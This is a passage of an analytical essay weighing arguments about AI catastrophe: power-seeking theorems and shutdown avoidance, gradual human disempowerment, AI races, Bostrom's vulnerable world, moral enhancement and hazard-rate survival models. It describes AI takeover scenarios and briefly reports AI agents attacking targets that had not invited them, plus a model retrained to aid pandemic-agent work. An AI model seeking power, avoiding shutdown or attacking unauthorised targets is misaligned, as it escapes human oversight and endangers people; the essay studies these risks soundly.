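1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
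3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim is hard to deny, but the forecast of catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI would have to be utterly unconcerned about such things to be willing to disempower humanity for the sake of its goals.

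Thorstad expects AI systems to be misaligned to some degree. By the usual definitions, even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. But he thinks the known examples, which involve very simple systems, fall far short of what the pessimists' argument requires. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad also tested GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, by telling it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

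The refusal is evidence against the old idea that a machine would take every instruction literally because it wouldn't understand what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do. A swindler can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it, and MIRI makes the same point about AI systems that pass ethics tests.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They imagine an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define the power of a state *s* as

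power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from it. The average is over the different sets of rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience, since each step the agent waits multiplies a reward's value by γ. In plain terms, an agent has power if it is well placed to get what it wants later, whatever that turns out to be.

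Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer. For example, suppose a very patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders. Shutdown gets the top reward in two of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would be best in only one in a hundred orders.

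Thorstad replies that an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone, perhaps in order to help humanity or save the whales. He also shows that the counting gives odd results. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the top reward in 80% of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and engineers could make AI safe just by offering it the chance. A defender of the theorem might say that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. Thorstad sympathises, but then the number of states is little evidence about shutdown either.

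He also questions whether the orders are equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but his genes and upbringing did not make the two sets equally likely, and training does not set an AI's goals at random either.

Thorstad seems to be right about the theorem. It counts the goals an agent could conceivably have, but the danger depends on which goals training tends to produce. His objection also applies to MIRI's comparison of AI's possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose, because training may make some goals more likely than others.

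But AI could still be dangerous even if the arguments for danger fail, and Thorstad may be asking the pessimists to prove more than they need to. He considers whether a *wide range* of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. If companies run millions of AI systems, one in a thousand seeking such power might be enough to cause a catastrophe, unless the others stopped them.

### Losing control without a takeover

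In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user intended. They start by giving two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and none of them can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every known society.

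In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI did the work for less, most people would lose both their usefulness as workers and their influence as customers.

States have similarly depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights. Public schools show how this dependence could end.

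Suppose it costs a government $120,000 to educate a child, and an educated worker pays an extra $5,000 a year in tax for 40 years. The government gets back $200,000, a gain of $80,000, so it has a financial reason to fund schools even if it doesn't care about children. Now suppose AI takes over most of the jobs that schools prepare people for, and the extra tax falls to $1,000 a year. The government gets back only $40,000 and loses $80,000 on each child. It would collect more tax by spending the money on power stations for data centres.

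Parents would object, as they would today. In the past they could have gone on strike, and the government could not have relied on soldiers from the same families to break it. If AI systems ran the factories, the tax offices and the army, a strike would not shut them down. Parents could still vote, but by then AI companies would pay most of the taxes, so they could threaten to leave. They could also fund campaigns and shape much of what voters read. If the cuts went through, the next generation would be less able to resist further cuts.

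Nobody's basic motives have to change for this to happen. What changes is how much the government needs the parents.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps because governments distribute AI profits, but they direct less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. People could also lose influence over culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without living believers.

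Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice this and stop it. They argue that each system would weaken the defences of the others, because companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to influence the laws and opinions that might restrain them. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would also tend to lose out to those that did not.

This is plausible but far from inevitable. Norway's government has a large income from oil and still educates its citizens well. Norway was already an established democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can keep serving people after the financial reason for doing so has weakened. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its citizens to do most of its work.

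Most people could also lose power without humanity as a whole losing it. If a few thousand owners controlled the AI systems, the result might be a terrible oligarchy, but humans would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners would have to delegate too, because AI systems would act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. The argument then depends on the owners being unable to take back control of decisions, which is harder to establish than the loss of jobs.

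*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. A war or a financial crash could break that pattern. The disruption might give people a chance to recover control, or make governments even keener to hand work to machines.

### Why change might be slower than either side expects

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control with ordinary institutions, and that treating it as a new species is a mistake. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

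Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a new AI method, developing it into products and getting people to use those products. Each stage can happen only so fast. A company might invent a better way to read X-rays this year, but hospitals would still have to buy the product, train their staff and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they reject a sudden takeoff. They call this their median forecast and attach no probabilities to it.

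If they are right, Amodei's cures will take longer to reach patients than he hopes, but the same delay will give people more time to catch dangerous mistakes and prevent the catastrophe that pessimists fear.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on how fast AI improves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They think both the executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and many of the industry's fiercest critics pay too little attention to what happens after someone builds a powerful system.

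They do not treat delay as good in itself. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, they ask how regulators could speed up the trials. They think resistance to self-driving cars does harm, because the cars are safer than human drivers. They would protect against disaster mainly through resilience, a society's ability to withstand accidents and attacks whether or not every AI system is aligned.

They have doubts about a sudden takeoff partly because AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This seems to conflict with Amodei's report in September that AI was greatly speeding up its own development, but both could be right because much of AI development consists of writing code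 and raising test scores, which a computer can check.

The pessimists accept that bottlenecks exist. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as being, at the very least, like a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, completing about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI agrees that they could not invent things 10,000 times as fast, just as a car that went 100 times faster would not let you buy groceries 100 times faster. But it argues that careful planning reduces the number of tests needed. Software developers try out several designs a day because testing is quick and easy, whereas the designers of a space probe plan carefully and simulate what they can. MIRI expects a superintelligence to plan every experiment as carefully as a space probe, and to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes because it could test them quickly.

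Slow adoption also protects people much less from an AI system that acts on its own than from AI they choose to use. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI cannot delay a system that doesn't need its cooperation. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had not invited them.

Slow adoption does not answer Kulveit and colleagues either, because their scenario is already slow. Decades of adoption would give people time to notice that they were losing influence, but that would help only if they acted. If competition pushed every company and ministry to keep adopting AI, people might still lose their influence, only later.

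The two sides also disagree about which mistake would be worse. MIRI wants an international halt to work on superintelligence because it thinks waiting for clear evidence could be fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Anyone unsure who is right has to weigh a chance of extinction against the more familiar harms of holding back a useful technology.

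### The steps that matter most

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a route to catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reasons to think that engineers cannot choose an AI's goals precisely. Their argument depends most on the next step, that a superintelligence would end up with no effective concern for people. Extinction is a serious danger if that is true, because even a trivial inconvenience would be enough reason not to spare anyone. People might well survive if a superintelligence had some effective concern for them, though perhaps without being in control.

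The weakest step in the argument from instrumental convergence is the inference from "power would be useful" to "the AI would take it whatever the harm to people". As with the other argument, whether that inference holds depends on what else the AI cares about. Because the two arguments share their weakest step, someone who finds both convincing should not count them as independent reasons for pessimism.

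Gradual disempowerment depends less on people losing their jobs than on votes, laws and property rights failing once institutions no longer need people. These protections would have to fail almost everywhere, and so badly that nobody could restore them. A few countries that kept effective control of their AI systems might prevent permanent disempowerment if they could hold their own against the rest.

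Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on the assumption that AI changes the world mainly through people and organisations that decide to adopt it. That has been true of earlier technologies, and it is a strong reason to expect medicine and government to change slowly. But it becomes a weaker reason to be confident about survival as AI systems carry out longer tasks on their own.

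## How the fixed-nature claim is used on both sides

Writers have used the claim that people's motives stay the same to argue for confidence in technology, fear of it, free markets, constant surveillance, and drugs that would make people kinder. The claim cannot support all of these conclusions by itself, so each writer must be adding other assumptions.

### More power for the same people

In *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) responded to the complaint that a person armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He argued that idealists had called for an end to war for centuries with little effect, but that chemists and aircraft pioneers then made war so destructive that governments set up the League of Nations. Haldane thought applied science tends to make injustices worse until ordinary people can no longer bear them and end them. He admitted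 that it might take "another world-war or two" to convince the majority, and that such a war might delay world organisation by a couple of thousand years.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell's reply, *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), is named after Daedalus's son, who learned to fly and died of his own rashness. Russell wrote that dogs overeat when their owners let them because they have inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is hard to find. He thought industry had similarly upset the balance between people's instincts and their circumstances, though he saw the serious danger as "over-fighting" rather than overeating.

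Russell worried more about rivalry than greed. Two rival oil companies could make more money by combining, just as two football teams could score more goals by cooperating, but the teams want to beat each other, and he thought big businesses and nations did too. He thought intelligence would make the world "almost a paradise" if people acted in their own long-term interest, but he doubted it would help much because people who feel an impulse to hurt someone persuade themselves that they will gain by it. If he was right, this is another reason to doubt that good advice from AI would prevent wars.

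Haldane and Russell both thought power was growing faster than self-control, and both saw hope in some kind of world government. Haldane expected fear of war to bring it about, whereas Russell expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose it by force. They disagreed mainly about whether people learn from disasters. Haldane's hope therefore requires disasters that are bad enough to teach a lesson but mild enough to leave people who can act on it. An AI accident that damaged a few companies might meet both conditions, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it.

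The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, relied on a different constant, the human reaction times and habits that largely fix how long an operation takes. Faster machines had therefore extended people's reach more than they had saved time. This was fairly safe while there was room to expand, but by 1955 technology's effects were approaching a global scale. AI may weaken his premise, because a system that doesn't have to wait for a person can also finish an operation much sooner. People would react no faster, so they would have less time to correct a mistake.

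Von Neumann saw no way to ban the dangerous inventions and keep the useful ones, because both depend on the same knowledge. He also doubted that sensible reasons to avoid war would restrain people, since such reasons had often failed before, in the later part of the essay, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints with comments. Yet the essay's closing passage, which appears in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, is hopeful and says that humans seem to have "a congenital ability to come through" such tests.

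He found both danger and hope in the human record. The hope is the weaker inference, partly because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. His own argument also weakens it, because humanity passed its earlier tests while it still had room to expand, and he thought that room had run out.

### How many people have access

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly assumes that human motives stay constant. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".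 By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

Bostrom's default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone forbids. No authority can reliably solve problems between states. Finally, people have a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives", which includes a few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

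To see how much depends on access, suppose that one person in ten million would use a means of mass killing if they had it. If *N* people have access and each has the same small chance *p* of using it, independently of the others, then

expected users = *N* × *p*

chance of at least one user = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| People with access | Expected users | Chance of at least one user |
| --- | --- | --- |
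| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

People are equally dangerous in every row. The first row might describe a secret weapons programme, and the last row a technique that anyone with a laptop and a modest laboratory could use. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual is larger than one person in a million, which would make the expected number of users in each row more than ten times as high.

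The people with access may differ from everyone else. A laboratory can screen its staff, which lowers *p*, but people who want to kill may also seek the means, which raises it. Many would-be killers will also fail. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *p* × *s*. Defences that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would reduce the ten expected attacks in the last row to 0.1, the same number as in the second row without defences.

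AI could change any of these quantities. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) doubts that safeguards on models that anyone can download will do much to limit access. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that retrained such a model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

Nielsen also has a good answer to the image of the baby with the matches. People controlled fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes, and installing alarms, not by making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He therefore asks how vulnerable the world is, which depends on its institutions as well as its inventions. He still worries that AI might discover new threats a hundred times faster, while many defences arrive only as fast as institutions can change.

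Bostrom thinks only very effective policing could deal with the worst cases. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, and software monitoring the feeds for signs of an attack. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He says little about the drawbacks and does not claim his hypothesis is true. But anyone who accepts his premise about motives should also apply it to the people who run the system. A few of them would presumably want to blackmail opponents or stay in power for life, and they could use the necklaces to do so.

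### Institutions for people who are not angels

James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist 51* (1788). "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, but the people who run a government aren't angels either. In the passage quoted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 51*, he says that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then control itself. He considers elections the main safeguard, but says experience had taught people that they need others.

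Madison's solution was to set officials' ambitions against each other by giving those in each branch of government both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. A senator who cares only about her own importance will still object when a president takes over the Senate's powers. The arrangement needs some public virtue, but much less than one that relies on every president to show restraint.

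The economist Thomas Sowell called this way of thinking the "constrained vision" in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987). People who hold it take human selfishness and ignorance as given, and judge institutions by the incentives they create. Those who hold the "unconstrained vision" think people can become much better, and put more trust in wise and well-meaning decision-makers.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen adopts the constrained vision, which he says means "taking people as they are". He argues that markets do not need good intentions, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that people get their dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. He adds that markets give peaceful work to people who would otherwise raise armies. He also expects AI to save lives, so he calls preventable deaths caused by holding it back "a form of murder".

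Markets work well in the butcher's case. If he sells bad meat, his customers notice and go elsewhere, so he has to improve or close. But someone who dies in a pandemic that began in a company's laboratory may never have bought anything from the company, and after an extinction there would be no customers left to go elsewhere.

Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. He takes this as proof that innovation is generous. However, inventors may also bear only a small part of the harm their technology causes. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a new AI system, and by Nordhaus's ratio everyone else gains $49 billion. Suppose the system also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, say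 $50 billion, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. On average, the company would profit by going ahead, but the world as a whole would lose $50 billion.

Nobody in this example is unusually wicked, so someone who takes people as they are might want inspections, compulsory insurance or a licence before release. Andreessen could reply that regulators are also self-interested and often know less than the companies. That is true, and a reason to design regulation carefully, but it doesn't show that companies need less oversight than officials do, and Madison distrusted anyone with too much power.

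The manifesto is less consistent about human nature than its praise for Sowell suggests. Andreessen also believes in "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" into people who can advance technology. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* objects that he quotes the Futurist Manifesto of 1909, whose author, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, had the kind of confidence in mastering nature that extends to human nature. The contradiction is fairly mild, though, because much of the transformation Andreessen describes is technical education and practical experience, and people can learn engineering without changing their basic motives.

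### Wants that outlast scarcity

A more reassuring argument is that life with AI will stay recognisable because people will keep wanting what they want now. Andreessen gives an economic version. He agrees with Milton Friedman that human wants are infinite, and concludes that demand is too and that job growth "can continue forever".

Endless wants guarantee human jobs only if people want some things specifically from other people, or if human work remains worth its cost for some other reason. A family may always want better food, more travel and longer lives, but if machines supply all of these more cheaply than people can, the family can spend more every year without employing anyone.

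People seem to want some things specifically from other people. The Technium's *Robots Will Make Us Better Humans*, an essay by Kevin Kelly, points out that human chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the best human player, even though a phone program can now beat almost anyone. Chess players want to beat other people, and spectators want to watch people under pressure. But very few players make a living from chess, so it is better evidence that people will have things to do than that they will have wages.

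Even with abundance, not everyone can have high status, so people who care about rank will keep competing for it. Much of ordinary life will therefore survive, including school prizes, gossip, fashion and local elections.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic, wrote an essay for The Free Press in May 2025 about how AI will change what it is to be human. Bari Weiss (2025), in *Today at 4 p.m*, said the essay was about "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced" and how people can survive it. Such a crisis presupposes that some human desires stay the same. A doctor who is proud of being the best diagnostician in her hospital will suffer when software overtakes her only because she still cares about her status. The same desire may lead her to seek status elsewhere, perhaps as the colleague whom frightened patients ask for or as the best alto in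 her choir. So a lasting desire for status would explain both why the change hurts and how people might recover from it.

It would also preserve the rivalry that Russell feared. The desire to come first can lead people to join a chess club or start an arms race, depending on what contests are available and what the competitors can do to one another.

Even if life stays recognisable, people might have no power over their future, a position Musk compared to that of chimpanzees. People could keep all their old wants and still lose control of everything that matters to their survival.

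### Changing human nature on purpose

Some people accept that growing power is deadly if human motives stay the same, and propose to change the motives. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their families and neighbours, think mainly about the near future, and feel more responsible for the harm they do than for the harm they allow. These dispositions served small groups well enough, but now a few people can kill millions, and billions can damage the climate without any of them feeling responsible.

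Persson and Savulescu therefore want research on *moral enhancement*, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They would add this to ordinary moral education, which they think works too slowly. They do not claim that effective treatments exist yet.

Their proposal faces a difficulty that Russell had already noticed. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with a drug that makes them benevolent. But he argued that the physiologists would have to take the drug first, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making soldiers ferocious. He concluded that even if people knew how to produce kindness, they would do it only if they were already kind. He also expected governments to prefer an injection that made ordinary people obedient.

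Russell exaggerated, because people do sometimes seek help to become better. A man with a violent temper may take medication for the sake of his children. But the people who most need treatment are often the least likely to ask for it, so a programme that relied on volunteers would miss most of the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom shows that even a successful programme might do little to reduce this danger. Suppose a new weapon will devastate civilisation if enough people are willing to use it, and nobody knows whether "enough" is one person or a million. That range covers six tenfold steps. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, halving the number of willing people moves that number down by less than a third of one step, and lowers the chance of disaster by only about 5 percentage points. Wider access could easily outweigh this gain. If a treatment halved the share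 of people willing to use the weapon while technology gave a hundred times as many people access to it, the expected number of users would still rise fiftyfold.

Ordinary selfishness presents a similar problem. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of humanity. If moral enhancement raised the saving needed to tempt them from 1% to 2%, it would prevent disaster only when the actual saving was between those figures.

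He is more hopeful where only a few governments have the dangerous power, because changing those few could make a large difference. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have much less reason to strike first. But Finns and Swedes get along without any change in human nature, so this example supports diplomacy at least as much as it supports medicine.

The philosopher John Harris objects to moral enhancement because he thinks it threatens freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made people able to stand "though free to fall". Harris argues that if a drug made it impossible to do wrong, there would be no virtue in doing right. He would rather help people reason better about what they ought to do.

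Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are not less free because cruelty repels them, and that a treatment could give others the same reasons and feelings. This answers part of the objection, since it is hard to believe that a woman loses valuable freedom when she no longer wants to poison a city. But to protect against the last few murderers, a treatment would have to reach nearly everyone, including people whose anger is justified. A government could then make its critics more agreeable and call this moral progress. Russell's worry about who controls the injections therefore seems more serious than the question of whether a person who cannot sin deserves praise.

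Francis Fukuyama opposes such changes for another reason. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that human dignity and equal rights depend on a shared human nature, which biotechnology threatens. If parents or governments could produce people with very different capacities and emotions, people might stop believing that everyone is equal. Fukuyama's warning assumes that human nature can change, and he argues that much of it should stay the same.

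Fukuyama is right that equality could suffer, but his argument does not show that every change to human nature is wrong. Societies already recognise the equal rights of people with very different abilities and temperaments. The danger depends more on who would receive the changes and who would choose them. Persson and Savulescu could answer that equal rights do little for people who die in a preventable catastrophe, but they would need to show that their treatment could prevent it.

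Kelly hopes for a gentler kind of improvement. He thinks technology has been changing human nature for a million years, and that people who have to teach ethics to robots will notice how shallow and inconsistent their own ethics are. AI companions that are always patient might also set a good example. But his main case suggests that self-interest can shape a machine's ethics before the machine has a chance to improve anyone. An engineer has to decide in advance whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers or a pedestrian, and Kelly says engineers generally favour the passengers because that is what buyers want.

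### When AI makes the decisions

The arguments so far assume that people decide what happens. If AI systems make more of the decisions, the general public's motives will matter less directly, but the motives of the people who build and deploy the systems will matter more. These people choose what to reward in training and how long to test a system before releasing it, and they do so under pressure from rivals.

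Bostrom gives an example in which this pressure is dangerous even though nobody wants a disaster. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance that the explosion would kill everyone, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

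They could also have got the number wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave.

An AI race between the United States and China could create similar pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers: the country that starts the race might lose it, the race might cause a war, and both countries might lose control of the AI. The third danger is new, because the weapons in earlier arms races could not take control from the winner.

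Rendall and colleagues think war could become more likely, partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Each side might overestimate its own strength, or fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, American leaders could start a race by acting as though China were already racing.

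Good intentions can make a race to build superintelligence more dangerous, even if no company is greedy or wants power for its own sake. Suppose a company thinks the chance of causing a catastrophe is 5% if it builds superintelligence first and 10% if its less careful rival does. Trying to win seems responsible. But if the rival makes the same estimate with the names reversed, both will hurry, and haste might raise the real chance to 15% whoever wins.

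Anthropic has long used an argument of this kind to defend its position among the leading AI companies. It holds that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risks, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers complain that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

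Anthropic's executives could be sincere and the company could still be racing. Their sincerity matters less than what rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down. If rivals would continue at the same speed, Anthropic's withdrawal might remove a careful developer and gain little time. But if its progress makes them hurry, its presence may add more danger than its care removes. Claims about human nature cannot settle this, because the answer depends on the rivals' finances, their governments and what they know about one another.

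The dropped commitments illustrate Madison's point, because a company that can release itself from a promise when keeping it becomes expensive is relying on its own virtue. Amodei recognises this problem and proposes outside evaluators and binding legislation, which would make restraint depend less on the character of whoever runs Anthropic. But until other companies and governments accept similar limits, competing ambitions in the AI industry will do little to check one another.

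Madison's solution may also work less well if AI systems replace the officials. He relied on the senator and the president having separate careers to protect. If copies of one AI model ran both offices, they might not have competing interests, and an error in the model could affect both. Nobody could then infer from the study of human ambition whether the two offices would check each other.

### What has to be added

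Anyone who predicts catastrophe on the grounds that human motives don't change has to show that dangerous abilities will reach enough people, or that a few rivals will be unable to hold back, and that defences will fail before anyone can learn from a smaller disaster. Predicting safety from the same motives requires showing that access will stay narrow or defences strong, that competitors can restrain one another, and that early mistakes will leave time to correct later ones. Where AI systems act on their own, both arguments also need evidence about what those systems pursue.

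Most of these additions are claims about technology and institutions, which people can investigate without first agreeing on what human nature is. They also explain why the fixed-nature claim sounds convincing in such different arguments. A reader who thinks of the Cold War will find the claim reassuring or alarming depending on whether they remember how leaders avoided nuclear war or how they came close to it.

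## Mathematical models of risk and survival

If an existential catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, humanity will almost certainly survive the next year but probably not the next 1,000. Economists and philosophers use models to work out how fast this risk must fall for humanity to have a long future, whether faster technological progress would help, and how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. These models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but not how dangerous AI is, because the modeler has to choose the level of risk.

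### Hazard rates and cumulative risk

Adding up the hazard rate (the yearly chance of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) over a period gives the *cumulative risk*. If δ(*t*) is the hazard rate at time *t*, then over the first *T* years

cumulative risk = ∫₀ᵀ δ(*t*) d*t*

chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Cumulative risk can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives a cumulative risk of 1 after 1,000 years and 10 after 10,000. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then e^(−1), or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is e^(−10), or about 0.005%.

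In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine whether faster technological progress makes humanity safer. In a draft from December 2024, they show that humanity has some chance of surviving for ever only if cumulative risk stays finite.

If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, each century adds half as much risk as the one before, and the total never exceeds 0.001 × 100 / ln 2, or about 0.144. Humanity then has about an 87% chance of surviving forever, leaving aside natural disasters, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not model. Small changes to this path make a large difference to the long-run chance of survival.

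| Yearly hazard rate | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival for 10,000 years | Survival for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves its distance from a floor of 0.01% every century | 79% | 32% | 0% |
| Starts at 0.1% and falls to a half of that after one century, a third after two, and so on | 79% | 63% | 0% |

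In the last row, risk has no floor and falls every year. Humanity still dies out eventually, because the risk falls too slowly for its sum over all years to be finite. Showing that risk will keep falling is therefore not enough to show that humanity can survive indefinitely.

On all four paths, humanity has a 90% to 93% chance of surviving the first century. People who had lived through that century would therefore have little evidence about which path they were on, or how likely humanity was to survive in the long run.

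### Human nature as a floor under risk

The condition for lasting survival also helps to show when a fixed human nature would doom humanity, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not apply it to human nature themselves. Unchanging motives rule out lasting survival only if they make cumulative risk infinite. They could do this by keeping the hazard rate above some floor, as in the third row of the table, or by making it fall too slowly, as in the fourth. If the hazard rate can fall towards zero fast enough while people stay as they are, lasting survival does not require human nature to change.

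Suppose a few people will always want to kill everyone, and one of them makes a serious attempt each year. If each attempt's chance of success stays at 1 in 10,000, the hazard rate is 0.01% a year, and one will eventually succeed. If defences improve so that the chance of success halves every century, attempts remain as frequent as before, but humanity has about a 99% chance of surviving all of them.

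To secure lasting survival, AI would have to remove any minimum level of risk that human motives create and keep the remaining risk falling fast enough, perhaps by strengthening such defences. It would also have to avoid creating a minimum of its own, since even a tiny yearly chance of a fatal malfunction would rule out lasting survival if it never shrank. AI could not solve the problem by permanently taking control away from people, because that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

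Lasting survival is a very demanding standard, however. A constant hazard rate of 0.01% per year leaves about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could accept that human nature keeps the risk from falling below such a level and still be optimistic.

### State risk, transition risk and speed

*State risk* lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition. The risk of nuclear war, for example, lasts as long as countries have nuclear weapons. Humanity runs a *transition risk* once, while introducing a new technology, such as the risk of setting the atmosphere on fire that worried Teller.

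The case for speed rests on state risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a state risk of 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is about 82%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 90%. Stopping at that stage would be worst, because humanity would stay in danger until a catastrophe happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that even going back to 1924 would not help. The world may have been safer then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

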